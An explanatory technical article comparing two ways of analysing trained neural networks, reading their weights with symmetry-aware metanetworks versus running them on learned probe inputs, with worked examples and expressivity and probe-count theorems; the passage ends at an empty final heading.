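# Reading Weights or Probing with Inputs: Two Ways to Analyze Trained Neural Networks

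## The two approaches and the problem they share

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training consists in setting them. What remains afterwards is a file that holds the weights and a description of how they connect. Since about 2020 researchers have treated collections of such files as data in their own right. They train a second model on the collection to predict properties of networks outside it: how accurate a network is, which images it learned from, whether someone hid a trigger in it. Two ways of doing this compete. Weight-reading takes the numbers in the file as input and never runs the network. Input-probing runs the network on a set of chosen inputs, called probes, and predicts from the responses. (The "linear probe" of interpretability research is something else, a classifier trained on a network's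 internal activations.)

Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* that public hubs such as Hugging Face host more than a million models, many of which lack information about their training. Suppose someone downloads an undocumented image classifier and wants to know how well it works. With labelled test images, they could run the classifier and count its errors in minutes. Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* that this would probably be a very strong baseline. But often nobody has the images, or nobody knows which images to use, and there may be no comparable test for what the network learned from.

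### Learning from a zoo of networks

Both approaches train a predictor that maps a network to its label. The training data, usually called a model zoo, is a collection of networks f1, …, fn with known labels y1, …, yn. The predictor is then tested on networks it was not trained on.

Unterthiner and colleagues built the Small CNN Zoo to train and test predictors of a network's accuracy. It holds about 120,000 small convolutional networks (networks that slide filters over an image), all with the same architecture and 4,970 weights each. The researchers trained roughly 30,000 on each of four image datasets and randomly varied the optimizer, learning rate, initialization and other settings. Each network is labeled with its accuracy on test images. For each dataset, they used 15,000 networks to train the predictor and the rest to test it.

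Unterthiner and colleagues used only one random seed per combination of settings. With more, networks that differed only in their seed could appear in both the predictor's training and test sets, and the predictor could succeed by recognizing near-duplicates. The researchers found this risk in an earlier collection with three seeds per combination, where the generalization gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) varied about a hundred times less among such networks than across the whole collection.

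Another common kind of zoo consists of implicit neural representations, or INRs. An INR is a small network trained to map pixel coordinates to pixel values, so that it stores a single image. Each network's label is the class of its image, for instance which handwritten digit it shows.

### One function, many files

The obstacle for anyone who wants to read weights directly is that the same function has a great many descriptions. Take a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, adds a bias and replaces a negative result by zero, an operation called ReLU. The output is the sum of the two results, each times an outgoing weight. Let neuron A have incoming weight 2, bias −1 and outgoing weight 3, and let neuron B have −1, 4 and 0.5:

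f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 0.5 · ReLU(−x + 4)

At x = 2, neuron A produces 3 and neuron B produces 2, so the output is 9 + 1 = 10. The file stores the incoming weights, then the biases, then the outgoing weights, as (2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 0.5). Listing neuron B first changes the file to (−1, 2, 4, −1, 0.5, 3). The output is still 10 at x = 2 and is unchanged at every other x, because the order of the terms does not affect their sum. However, every position in the file now holds a different number. The straight-line distance between the two lists is about 9.0, which is more than the length of either list as a vector (about 5.6).

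Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function a network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. For a network W2 σ(W1 x), where σ is applied to each neuron separately, any permutation matrix P turns the weights (W2, W1) into equivalent weights (W2 Pᵀ, P W1). A hidden layer of n neurons has n! orderings. The networks in the Small CNN Zoo have three layers of 16 filters, which can be reordered in the same way, so each network has (16!)³, or about 9 × 10³⁹, equivalent weight files.

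An ordinary fully connected network that takes the flattened list as input learns separate coefficients for each position. But the first position may describe neuron A in one file and neuron B in another. The network therefore cannot apply what it learns from one ordering to the others unless it also learns how from the training examples, and any zoo covers only a tiny fraction of the orderings.

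Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces*, measured how much this reduces accuracy. They trained one INR for each image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested how well several predictors could identify the digit from the weights. A fully connected network on flattened weights reached 17.55% accuracy, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Adding copies of the training networks with their neurons randomly reordered raised this to 29.26%. Realigning the neurons of all networks beforehand, which is a hard computational problem, gave 58.98%. Their architecture, which has the symmetry built in, reached 85.71%.

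Reordered copies can do much better than that if there are enough of them. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) retrained the last part of a pretrained image network 60,000 times, each time to pick out one of 1,000 image classes, and trained a transformer to name the class from the new weights. The right class was among its top ten guesses 47% of the time. Adding reordered copies raised this to 86.2%, with gains continuing up to 400 copies per original. The transformer can therefore learn the symmetry, but it needs a very large number of examples.

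How well flattened weights work also depends on the property being predicted. On the Small CNN Zoo, they predict accuracy very well. For networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Unterthiner and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.970 with boosted decision trees (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the mean). The weights of the last layer alone gave 0.969. Accuracy seems to be related to coarse features of the weights that stay the same when neurons are reordered. For example, it often correlated with the range of the biases in the first and last layers. The digit stored in an INR depends on how particular neurons combine, so the arbitrary order of the neurons makes it harder to predict from flattened weights.

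### Reading the weights

The simplest remedy is to compute only quantities that don't depend on order. Unterthiner and colleagues separated the weights from the biases in each of a zoo network's four layers, then computed the mean, the variance and five percentiles (the minimum, the quartiles and the maximum) of each group. This gave 4 × 2 × 7 = 56 numbers instead of 4,970. On the greyscale CIFAR-10 networks, these statistics raised R² from 0.970 to 0.984, cutting the unexplained variance nearly in half. The researchers attribute the gain to the shorter input and to the difficulty of learning to sort numbers, so it is weak evidence about symmetry itself.

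A predictor trained on the statistics of networks from one dataset also ranked networks from another, with a Kendall's tau between 0.60 and 0.80. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect ordering. On much larger residual networks, and with statistics of the last layer only, tau fell to between 0.28 and 0.59 for test accuracy.

Statistics of each layer's weights don't capture the wiring between neurons. In the two-neuron network, if we swap the neurons' incoming weights and biases but leave the outgoing weights in place, every layer keeps the same mean, variance and percentiles, but the output at x = 2 drops from 10 to 7.5. Atkinson ran a similar test on his transformer by shuffling neurons without moving their other connections to match. Its performance fell with each layer shuffled but was still well above chance after the first, so the transformer had learned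 something about the wiring but also relied on the overall distribution of the weights.

A more ambitious remedy keeps the wiring and builds the symmetry into the predictor. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) uses the word metanetwork for a network that takes another network's weights as input. An equivariant metanetwork T satisfies T(σW) = σT(W) for every reordering σ of the hidden neurons, so reordering the input reorders the output in the same way. A predictor P of a single number, such as accuracy, should be invariant, meaning P(σW) = P(W), and a final step that sums over all positions makes it invariant.

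The deep weight-space network (DWSNet) of Navon and colleagues stacks layers with this property. For a list of biases, the only linear operation with this property multiplies each bias by one shared coefficient and adds a multiple of the sum of all biases. With coefficients 2 and 1, the biases (−1, 4), whose sum is 3, become (1, 11), and the reordered biases (4, −1) become (11, 1). The layer has two learned coefficients regardless of the number of neurons, because giving each neuron its own coefficients would break the symmetry.

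For a weight matrix somewhere in the middle of the network, the layer adds up four contributions:

- The matrix itself. As Zhou, Finn and Harrison (2024), in *Universal Neural Functionals*, spell out, a symmetric linear operation on one matrix can use only the entry, the sum of its row, the sum of its column and the sum of the whole matrix, each with a learned coefficient.
- The matrices just before and just after. Each shares one layer of neurons with the matrix being updated, so the DWSNet sums it down to one number per shared neuron and copies that number along the matching row or column.
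- The more distant matrices. No neurons are shared here, and only the total of each matrix enters, times a learned coefficient.
- The first and last matrices. They touch the network's inputs and outputs, whose order is fixed, so along those sides ordinary fully connected operations are allowed.

Navon and colleagues prove that every linear layer that respects the symmetry is such a combination of summing, copying and ordinary linear maps. They acknowledge that the layer structure fits one specific architecture, that the implementation is somewhat complicated, and that they found DWSNets hard to train on some tasks.

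Graph metanetworks are not tied to one architecture. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* (Kofinas et al., 2024) represents the network as a graph in which each neuron is a node with its bias as a feature, and each weight is a feature of the edge between two neurons. A graph neural network then updates these features in rounds. In each round, a small learned function combines the features of each edge with those of its two end nodes. Each node adds up the results from its edges and updates its own features, and then each edge updates its features from those of its end nodes. After several rounds, the predictor pools the features and outputs its estimate. The same small functions apply to every hidden node and edge, and the sums ignore order, so the symmetry among hidden neurons holds without special design. Input and output nodes get individual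 markers because swapping two pixels or two classes changes the function the network computes.

Convolutions need some care to represent as a graph because each filter weight takes part in many computations. The four weights of a 2 × 2 filter feed about a thousand activations on a 32 × 32 image, so a graph with one edge per use would grow with the image. Lim and colleagues make each channel a node and give every parameter exactly one edge, and they extend the scheme to attention layers, normalization and residual connections. One predictor can then handle networks of different depths and types. However, Atkinson describes graph architectures as elegant but slow and memory-intensive, and Kahana and colleagues doubt that methods that treat every neuron as a separate token will scale to large networks.

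Scaling creates another redundancy besides neuron order. In the example, doubling neuron A's incoming weight and bias to 4 and −2 and halving its outgoing weight to 1.5 leaves the function unchanged, but no reordering turns one file into the other. Navon and colleagues left scaling symmetries to future work, and later metanetworks handle some of them, one symmetry at a time.

### Running the network on chosen inputs

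Input-probing goes around all of this. Choose k probes p1, …, pk, run the network f on each, join the outputs into one list and give the list to an ordinary classifier C. In the notation of Kahana and colleagues the prediction is

ŷ = C(f(p1), f(p2), …, f(pk))

In the plain version, the probes are arrays of numbers trained together with C, so they need not be natural images. Training backpropagates the prediction error through C and then through the network under study, whose weights stay frozen, and adjusts each probe slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Over the whole zoo, this moves the probes towards inputs on which networks with different labels respond differently. With 128 probes and ten output classes, C receives 1,280 numbers, however many weights the network has.

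The symmetry problem disappears because hidden neurons never enter the list. The only orderings that affect C are those of the input pixels and output classes, which are the same for every network in the zoo. Both files of the two-neuron network return 10 for the probe x = 2, and so does the rescaled network. Redundancies in the weights do not affect the results of probing, including those that nobody has catalogued. However, probing requires inputs and outputs to mean the same thing across the zoo. If class 3 is "cat" in one network and "truck" in another, the outputs have the same ordering problem as hidden neurons.

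The same indifference also limits this kind of predictor. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024) note in *Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* that it cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function, even if they use different algorithms. This is not a problem for predicting function-level properties, which depend only on the network's input-output behaviour, such as accuracy on a given test set, but parameter-level properties, such as the norm of the weights, can differ between the two networks.

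### Origin in the evaluation of policies

The method comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. A policy is the network that selects the agent's action in each situation, or state, and evaluating a policy means estimating how much reward it will collect. In *Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020), Harb and colleagues wanted a single network that could evaluate many policies. Feeding it a policy's weights would have required at least one input per weight. They instead proposed "network fingerprinting", in which the evaluator uses the actions the policy selects in a few synthetic states. Backpropagation trains these states jointly with the evaluator.

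For a linear policy, the two approaches can be equivalent. If the policy has weights θ, its response to a state φ is θᵀφ, a weighted sum of the weights. The first layer of an evaluator that reads θ directly also computes weighted sums of θ, so with suitable probing states the two evaluators are exactly equivalent. Once the policy has a hidden layer, many weight settings produce the same policy, and *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) attributes the advantage of fingerprinting to this. The paper also uses the fingerprinting evaluator to improve policies, and reports the convenient side effect that its gradients point only towards weight changes that alter the actions in the probing states.

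In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), Faccio and colleagues report that in Swimmer, a simulated locomotion task, a randomly initialized policy could learn optimal behaviour from knowing how to act in only three learned states. In Hopper, another such task, it took five. Both tasks involve simple bodies, and the researchers noted that different policies may need different probing states. Herrmann and colleagues built on this work by extending fingerprinting to recurrent networks, which process sequences, and adding adaptive probing, where each probe depends on the network's responses to earlier ones.

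### Software analysis and rival names

Kahana and colleagues compare the choice to one that security analysts face with an unknown program. Static analysis examines the code without running it, while dynamic analysis runs the program on selected inputs and studies the outputs. They observe that dynamic methods often do better on binary code, so they tried plain probing on networks. It rivalled elaborate metanetworks, which was unexpected at the time.

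The comparison also suggests a weakness, since a program that misbehaves only on one password can pass any number of dynamic tests. Atkinson makes a similar argument for reading weights. He says the weights and architecture together determine the network's behaviour on every possible input, whereas techniques tied to particular data may miss behaviour that only a rare combination of features triggers. He argues that reading weights could reveal such behaviour in theory, and presents it as a complement to methods that use activations.

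The two approaches have no settled names. Herrmann and colleagues call weight-reading "mechanistic" and input-probing "functionalist". The first label is easily confused with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's internal computation and routinely runs the network to do so. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "model-based" and "model-free", terms that already have another meaning in reinforcement learning.

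### How much access each method needs

The names also don't indicate how much access to the network a method needs. Han and colleagues recommend model-free methods when the weights are unavailable, but some of the methods they list as model-free need the network's internals. Four levels of access are worth distinguishing.

| Access to the unseen network | What the predictor receives | Methods |
|---|---|---|
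| Queries through an interface | Final outputs for each probe | Output probing: policy fingerprinting, plain probing in Kahana and colleagues |
| A running copy with readable internals | Final outputs and the values of intermediate layers | Hidden-activation probing: the "probe features" of Kofinas and colleagues |
| Individual weight matrices | Products of a matrix with learned vectors | Layer probing |
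| All weights and the architecture | Every parameter, or statistics of them | Layer statistics, DWSNets, graph metanetworks |

Recording hidden activations brings back a milder form of the neuron-ordering problem. At x = 2, the example's hidden layer yields (3, 2) in one file and (2, 3) in the other. Kofinas and colleagues address this by attaching each activation to its neuron's node in the graph, so their method needs the metanetwork as well as the probes. Layer probing, which researchers have used on large public checkpoints, is very different from output probing because it multiplies a weight matrix by learned vectors instead of running the whole network.

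Anyone who has all the weights and the architecture can also run the network, so probing is possible wherever full weight-reading is. Probing is also possible when a company offers a model only through an interface, but then only the first row of the table remains available, and that row is less informative if the interface returns a class name without the probabilities.

Learning the probes by gradient descent requires the weights of the networks in the zoo, because errors must be passed back through those networks. Once the probes are fixed, an analyst can examine an unseen network by feeding it the probes and reading its outputs, without access to its weights. Output probing therefore suits an analyst who has a zoo of open networks and wants to examine a closed one, provided that the closed network takes the same kind of input and resembles the networks in the zoo.

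## Theory: what each approach can represent

An analyst who holds a network's weights can both read them and run the network. For fully connected networks, mathematicians can now mostly answer whether either approach allows predictions that the other rules out, however much training data there is. Their theorems concern expressive power, meaning what a predictor can compute under some setting of its learned coefficients. They don't cover whether training on a model zoo would find that setting.

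### Four kinds of target

In *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026) classify computations on a network's weights by whether the result is a list of numbers or a new network, and by whether it depends only on the function the network computes or on the particular weights.

| Target | Examples | When equivariant metanetworks can approximate it |
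|---|---|---|
| Function-level quantity (function to numbers) | Test accuracy; the digit stored in an INR | Always |
| Permutation-invariant quantity of the weights (weights to numbers) | Norm of the weights; curvature of the training loss around them | If no two neurons in a hidden layer share a bias |
| Map from function to function | Editing the image in an INR; adapting a classifier to new data | If biases are distinct and the architecture is large enough |
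| Map from weights to weights | Choosing which weights to delete (pruning); predicting gradients | If biases are distinct |

"Can approximate" has an exact meaning. Take a bounded set K of weight settings v for one fixed architecture, and write f_v for the function that v computes. Metanetworks can approximate a function-level quantity Ψ if, for every tolerance ε > 0, some metanetwork Φ satisfies

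|Ψ(f_v) − Φ(v)| < ε for every v in K

A family of predictors is universal for a kind of target if it can approximate every continuous target of that kind. To approximate a map from weights to weights, a metanetwork must get every output weight right, whereas for a map from functions to functions, it only needs to output weights that compute the right function.

Accuracy fits the definition only loosely because it jumps when a tiny change in the outputs flips the predicted class of a test image. Strictly, the theorem covers smooth substitutes for accuracy, such as the average loss on the test set.

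### Simulating a forward pass

Universality for function-level quantities rests on one construction, introduced for DWSNets by Navon and colleagues, in which a metanetwork simulates a forward pass of its input network. The example here uses the two-neuron network from the previous section, with incoming weights (2, −1), biases (−1, 4) and outgoing weights (3, 0.5), and the probe x = 2. The metanetwork, which can store several numbers at each weight and bias, proceeds as follows.

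1. It copies the probe's value to each first-layer weight. The two positions now hold the pairs (2, 2) and (−1, 2).
2. A small network, the same one at every position, multiplies the two numbers in each pair. The products are 4 and −2.
3. For each neuron, the metanetwork sums the products on its incoming weights and adds the bias, which gives 3 and 2.
4. It applies ReLU at each neuron. Both values are positive, so they stay 3 and 2.
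5. It copies these values to the outgoing weights, multiplies again to get 9 and 1, and sums to 10, the network's true output.

A deeper network needs more rounds of the same steps. Every step respects permutation symmetry, so if the file lists neuron B first, each intermediate value moves with its neuron and the final sum is still 10.

Only the multiplication is approximate. A metanetwork built from ReLUs computes piecewise linear functions, so it cannot multiply two varying numbers exactly. But a product can be written in terms of squares, as ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and a piecewise linear function can approximate squaring as closely as needed over a bounded range. This is one reason the theorem restricts weights and inputs to bounded sets.

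Dayan and colleagues use the construction to prove universality. If two networks compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input x*. A metanetwork that simulates a forward pass at x* returns different numbers for the two, so metanetworks can separate any two networks with different functions. By a general theorem about symmetric architectures, these metanetworks can approximate any continuous quantity that takes equal values on every pair of networks they cannot separate. Any quantity that depends only on a network's function meets this condition, because networks they cannot separate compute the same function. Navon and colleagues had proved a narrower version, which required some further assumptions and covered only targets that change at most in proportion to the change in the function.

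The same construction lets a metanetwork run k simulated forward passes side by side and apply a classifier C to the results, so it can approximate the probing predictor C(f(p1), …, f(pk)) for any fixed set of probes. If output probing beats a metanetwork on the same zoo, the advantage must come from what each predictor learns from limited data, how well gradient descent trains it, or the computing resources it needs, because the probes cannot supply information that the weights lack.

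There are good reasons to expect such an advantage. Even before training, a probing predictor can get exact outputs by running the network, whereas a metanetwork would have to learn to copy, multiply and sum from labelled examples. It would also have to run a small network for each multiplication in the original. The theorem does not address these differences, and Dayan and colleagues leave optimization and generalization to future work.

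Earlier results suggest that universality is a poor guide to performance. Herrmann and colleagues note that a large enough ordinary network on flattened weights is universal, and that layer statistics are not. Yet flattened weights worked badly for identifying the digits stored in INRs, while layer statistics predicted the accuracy of small image classifiers very well.

### Where weight-reading needs distinct biases

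Dayan and colleagues also proved that DWSNets, two versions of the closely related neural functional networks, and the graph architectures of Lim, Kofinas and their respective colleagues can all approximate the same set of targets. The proof rebuilds the layers of each architecture from those of another. For example, a few DWSNet steps can reproduce one round of updates in a graph network by copying each neuron's features to its weights, applying a small network at each weight, summing the results at each neuron and updating the neuron.

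Both approaches also fail to distinguish some different networks. Dayan and colleagues construct two networks with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. All biases are zero and all weights are 0 or 1. Each hidden neuron connects to exactly two neurons in the other hidden layer. These connections form a single ring of eight neurons in one network and two separate rings of four in the other. Reordering the neurons cannot turn one network into the other, because the weight matrix between the hidden layers has rank 3 in the first network and rank 2 in the second.

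A graph metanetwork updates each neuron from the features of its neighbours. In the ring example, all neurons within a layer start with equal features and have equal neighbours, so they stay equal in every round, and the metanetwork makes the same prediction for both networks. This is correct for any property of the function they compute, since both compute 8 · ReLU(x). But no metanetwork of this family can approximate a quantity that differs between the two networks. Herrmann and colleagues list DWSNets as universal under the conditions that Navon and colleagues set, and the ring example shows that this universality cannot extend to every permutation-invariant property of the weights.

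The neural functional transformer, an attention-based architecture, is the one exception to the equivalence. Its attention compares rows of a weight matrix with each other. It can tell the two networks apart because some rows are identical in the network with two rings, while none are in the network with one ring.

The problem disappears if no two neurons in a layer have the same bias, because one can then sort the neurons by bias. Both files of the two-neuron network become (2, −1, −1, 4, 3, 0.5), since −1 comes before 4. A flexible enough network can approximate any continuous quantity from the sorted list, and Dayan and colleagues show that metanetworks can approximate the sorting with their own layers. They argue that exact ties are unlikely after ordinary training, but more likely in heavily quantized networks, which store each number in a few bits. When all biases are distinct, the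 neural functional transformer is as expressive as the other architectures.

### Same function, different weights

Output probing also has a universality guarantee for function-level properties. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite Probes Suffice* that finitely many probes are enough for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. But output probing cannot distinguish two networks that compute the same function, so the guarantee does not extend to properties that depend on more than the function. Herrmann and colleagues therefore do not count probing encoders as universal.

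Two networks with one hidden neuron each make this concrete:

f(x) = 3 · ReLU(2x)  g(x) = 0.3 · ReLU(20x)

The networks f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x) and g(x) = 0.3·ReLU(20x) both return 0 for negative x and 6x for positive x, so no probe can tell them apart from their outputs. But the norm of the weights is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6 for f and √(0.3² + 20²) ≈ 20 for g. A predictor of this norm that receives only outputs must give the same answer for both networks, so its error is at least 8.2 on one of them. A single metanetwork layer that sums the first-layer weights returns 2 for f and 20 for g. Probing hidden activations also separates the two networks, because at x = 1 the hidden neuron's value is 2 in f and 20 in g.

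Such twins may be rare in a real zoo, because many training recipes penalize the squared norm. For a ReLU neuron whose two weights multiply to 6, the penalty is smallest when both equal √6, which gives a norm of about 3.5. Networks trained this way should resemble f much more than g, and their outputs would then carry much information about the norm. An output-probing predictor may therefore estimate a parameter-level property well across a zoo, even though it cannot distinguish two networks with the same function.

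### When the function determines the weights

The example depends on ReLU. With tanh, an S-shaped activation that levels off at −1 and 1, the two networks compute different functions. At x = 1, 3 · tanh(2x) is about 2.89 and 0.3 · tanh(20x) is about 0.30. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that the function such a network computes almost determines its weights.

Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, give a modern statement of the theorem, which goes back to Sussmann (1992). It covers networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, none of them redundant. A neuron is redundant in any of these cases:

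- Its incoming weights are all zero, so it only adds a constant.
- Its outgoing weights are all zero, so it adds nothing.
- Another neuron has the same incoming weights and bias, up to a common change of sign, so the two can merge.

If two tanh networks without redundant neurons compute the same function, they have the same number of hidden neurons, and their weights differ only by reordering neurons and flipping signs. A sign flip negates a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together. This leaves the function unchanged because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). For example, 3 · tanh(2x) equals −3 · tanh(−2x).

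The function computed by a single tanh neuron reveals much more about its weights than the function computed by a single ReLU neuron. If x may take complex values, a · tanh(wx + b) becomes infinite at regularly spaced points. The spacing is π/|w|, which gives the size of the incoming weight. The position of the points then gives the bias, and the strength of the infinities gives the outgoing weight, except that flipping the signs of a, w and b together leaves the function unchanged. A ReLU neuron, a · ReLU(wx + b), has only a kink at x = −b/w, where the slope changes by a|w|. This change determines the product of a and |w| but not each separately, so a = 3 and w = 2 give the same change in slope as a = 0.3 and w = 20.

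Fefferman (1994) extended the result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019), his proof also uses infinities of this kind, whose geometry encodes the network's depth, layout, weights and biases. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) describes his result as the first such result for multi-layer networks and notes that it requires certain structural conditions.

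For the networks these theorems cover, the limit on output probing largely disappears. Reordering neurons and flipping signs do not change the norm of the weights, so the function determines the norm, and in principle the outputs do too. Outputs still cannot determine some properties of the parameters, such as the sum of the first-layer weights, which is 2 for 3 · tanh(2x) and −2 for the equivalent −3 · tanh(−2x).

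The limit still applies to ReLU rescaling, which Herrmann and colleagues set aside because recurrent networks usually have other activations. It also applies to redundant neurons. For example, 3 · tanh(2x) equals 10 · tanh(2x) − 7 · tanh(2x), a network with two hidden neurons and a norm of about 12.5. Replacing 10 and −7 with any other two numbers that sum to 3 gives the same function.

In the remaining case, the networks differ in architecture. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies produces a wider network that computes the same function. Output probing ignores the change in width, which helps when the target depends only on the function, but a weight-reading method must be designed to ignore it. For example, *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) places weights of all widths in one space, where a network and its widened copy are the same point.

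Exact uniqueness is also less useful when outputs have finite precision, because, as Bioli and colleagues warn, networks with nearly the same function need not have nearly the same weights. For example, the output of 0.001 · tanh(1000x) never exceeds 0.001 in size, so the network is almost indistinguishable from one that always returns zero, yet its weights have a norm of 1,000. The researchers prove that if a network has no redundant neurons, the weights of same-size networks that approach its function stay bounded. The theorem does not specify how close the functions have to be.

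### Editing and generating weights

The other two kinds of target, maps from function to function and from weights to weights, require a new set of weights as output. An equivariant metanetwork can produce one directly because it stores a number for every weight and bias. But the new network then has the same architecture as the original, which may be too small to represent the edited function.

Suppose we want to mirror a function around zero by replacing f(x) with f(|x|). The two-neuron ReLU network has kinks at x = 0.5 and x = 4. The mirrored function has kinks at −4, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 4, but a network with two hidden ReLUs can have at most two. Dayan and colleagues prove that for any fixed ReLU architecture, there are natural edits that no metanetwork of this type can approximate. Their example is zooming out from an image or scene, which shrinks the old content and adds new content around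 it.

As a simple remedy, they propose having the metanetwork output k networks and averaging their results. They tested this on the task of thickening the strokes in INRs of MNIST digits. With k = 8, the mean squared error (in hundredths) fell from 2.29 to 1.36 for a DWSNet and from 1.96 to 1.06 for a graph metanetwork. The best earlier method had reached 1.60. This fits the theory, but averaging several predictions often reduces squared error anyway, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. The same benchmark shows that equal expressive power implies little about performance. The DWSNet and the graph metanetwork differ even with k = 1, and the neural functional transformer, which can separate the ring networks, has an error of 5.10.

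Output probing alone cannot perform this kind of edit, because a network's outputs do not depend on the order in which the file lists the neurons. Let W be the network's weights, and let T be a rule that decides whether to keep or delete each hidden neuron in a layer. If the neurons are reordered, the decisions should be reordered in the same way, so T(σW) = σT(W) for every reordering σ. If T uses only the network's outputs, then T(σW) = T(W), since reordering leaves the outputs unchanged. Then T(W) = σT(W) for every σ, so T must either keep all the neurons in the layer or delete them all.

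In the two-neuron network, suppose the rule is to keep the neuron listed first and delete the other. The smaller network returns 9 at x = 2 if the file lists A first and 1 if it lists B first, even though the full networks in the two files give the same response to every probe.

For a map from function to function there is a way around this, since only the resulting function matters. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for networks with smooth activations, a second network ψ can take the probe responses together with a query point y and approximate the edited function's value at y:

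ψ(f(p1), …, f(pN), y)

Applied to an INR, this would produce the edited image pixel by pixel, but the image would be represented by ψ and the stored responses, and the INR's own weights would not change. One could also train a generator to turn the responses into a complete weight file. The generator would produce a new network instead of editing the given one, and it would have to output one of the many weight files that compute the desired function.

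Neither workaround helps with pruning or gradient prediction, because the answer has to refer to particular weights in the original file. An analyst who has those weights can still use a probing predictor to change them by passing gradients from its prediction back through the network, as *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* does to improve policies. This edit uses the weights as well as the outputs.

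## Theory: how many probes identify a network

If two networks return the same outputs on every probe, an output-probing predictor must give them the same label. Output probing can therefore match weight-reading on function-level properties only if the probes separate every pair of networks that compute different functions. When the activations are smooth, a finite list of probes is enough to do this, even though a network accepts infinitely many inputs. Sarangi and colleagues work out how long the list has to be.

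### Networks with analytic activations

The main theorem covers networks with analytic activations. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point. Tanh, sigmoid and sine are analytic, but ReLU is not, because it has a kink at zero. An analytic function that is zero on some interval, however short, is zero everywhere.

Let q be the number of parameters in the architecture, and draw 2q + 1 probes at random. With probability one, the following then holds for all weight settings θ1 and θ2 at once:

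f(pj; θ1) = f(pj; θ2) for j = 1, …, 2q + 1 implies f(x; θ1) = f(x; θ2) for every x

Nobody has to train these probes or adapt them to a particular network.

Polynomials show why a finite number of probes can be enough. There are infinitely many straight lines, but two points determine one. More generally, n + 1 points determine a polynomial of degree at most n, which has n + 1 coefficients. If two such polynomials agree at n + 1 points, their difference has degree at most n and n + 1 zeros. Only the zero polynomial has that many, so the two polynomials are the same.

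Networks need about twice as many because the difference between two networks is generally not a network of the same architecture. The difference depends on the weights of both networks, so it has 2q adjustable numbers. Each probe on which the two networks must agree adds one equation and, roughly speaking, removes one degree of freedom from the pairs that compute different functions. After 2q probes only isolated pairs can remain, and one more probe eliminates them. The proof makes this precise using the Finite Witness Theorem, a general result about analytic functions.

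For an INR with two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and one output, the count is

q = (2 × 32 + 32) + (32 × 32 + 32) + (32 + 1) = 1,185

and the theorem asks for 2,371 probes. The INRs in the experiments of Sarangi and colleagues have three outputs, which raises q to 1,251 and the bound to 2,503. In those experiments the researchers used 128 probes. With one output per probe, 128 numbers cannot pin down 1,185 freely varying weights, so probing at this scale does not identify the network.

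Probing may not need to identify the network completely. Someone who wants to know which handwritten digit an INR stores can evaluate it at the 784 pixel positions of a 28 × 28 image and look at the result. This takes a third of the probes in the bound. It doesn't determine the INR's values between the pixels, but those aren't needed to recognize the digit. The trained networks in a zoo also differ in far fewer ways than arbitrary weight settings do.

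For arbitrary weight settings, the bound is close to the best possible. The researchers construct sine networks with one hidden layer for which whole regions of probe choices fail to identify the network when there are 2q − 2 probes or fewer. Randomly drawn probes therefore have a positive probability of failing, so no general guarantee of this kind can use fewer than 2q − 1 probes. They do not claim that every activation function needs this many.

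### From separation to universality

Universality follows from separation, as it does for metanetworks. If the probes separate all functions in the family, each list of responses belongs to only one function, so any label determined by the function is also determined by the responses. When inputs and weights stay within closed, bounded sets, every continuous label is a continuous function of the responses, and some classifier C on top of the probes can approximate it to any desired accuracy.

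The number of probes stays at 2q + 1 for any property and any permitted error, however small. Only C has to grow, and the theorem doesn't limit its size. Output probing can therefore represent the same continuous function-level properties of analytic networks as the equivariant metanetworks that Dayan and colleagues analyzed.

### A hat between two probes

No finite list works for all ReLU networks. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the probes are the 21 points 0, 0.05, 0.10, …, 1. Three hidden neurons can form a "hat":

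h(x) = ReLU(x − 0.305) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.325) + ReLU(x − 0.345)

All three terms are zero up to x = 0.305. The function then rises to 0.02 at x = 0.325, falls back to zero at x = 0.345, and stays at zero because the terms cancel. At the probe x = 0.35, for example, the terms are 0.045, −0.05 and 0.005, which add up to 0. The hat lies between the probes at 0.30 and 0.35, so all 21 responses are zero.

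A narrower hat from 0.315 to 0.335 also returns zero on every probe, but its peak is 0.01 instead of 0.02. Multiplying the outgoing weights by 1,000 raises the two peaks to 20 and 10 without changing the response to any probe. Adding probes doesn't help, because a narrow enough hat always fits between two neighbouring probes.

A tanh network cannot do exactly this, but it can come very close. The function

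tanh(2000(x − 0.32)) − tanh(2000(x − 0.33))

is about 2 at x = 0.325. At the two nearest probes it is about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, and elsewhere it is smaller still. The network has seven parameters including an output bias, so the theorem asks for only 15 probes to separate it from a network that always returns zero. With exact outputs, 15 random probes would do so. With the roughly 16 digits that computers normally carry, the two networks look the same on the probes. The sharp line between analytic and ReLU networks therefore depends on infinite precision, and steep analytic networks have much the same problem in practice.

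### Agreement on most inputs

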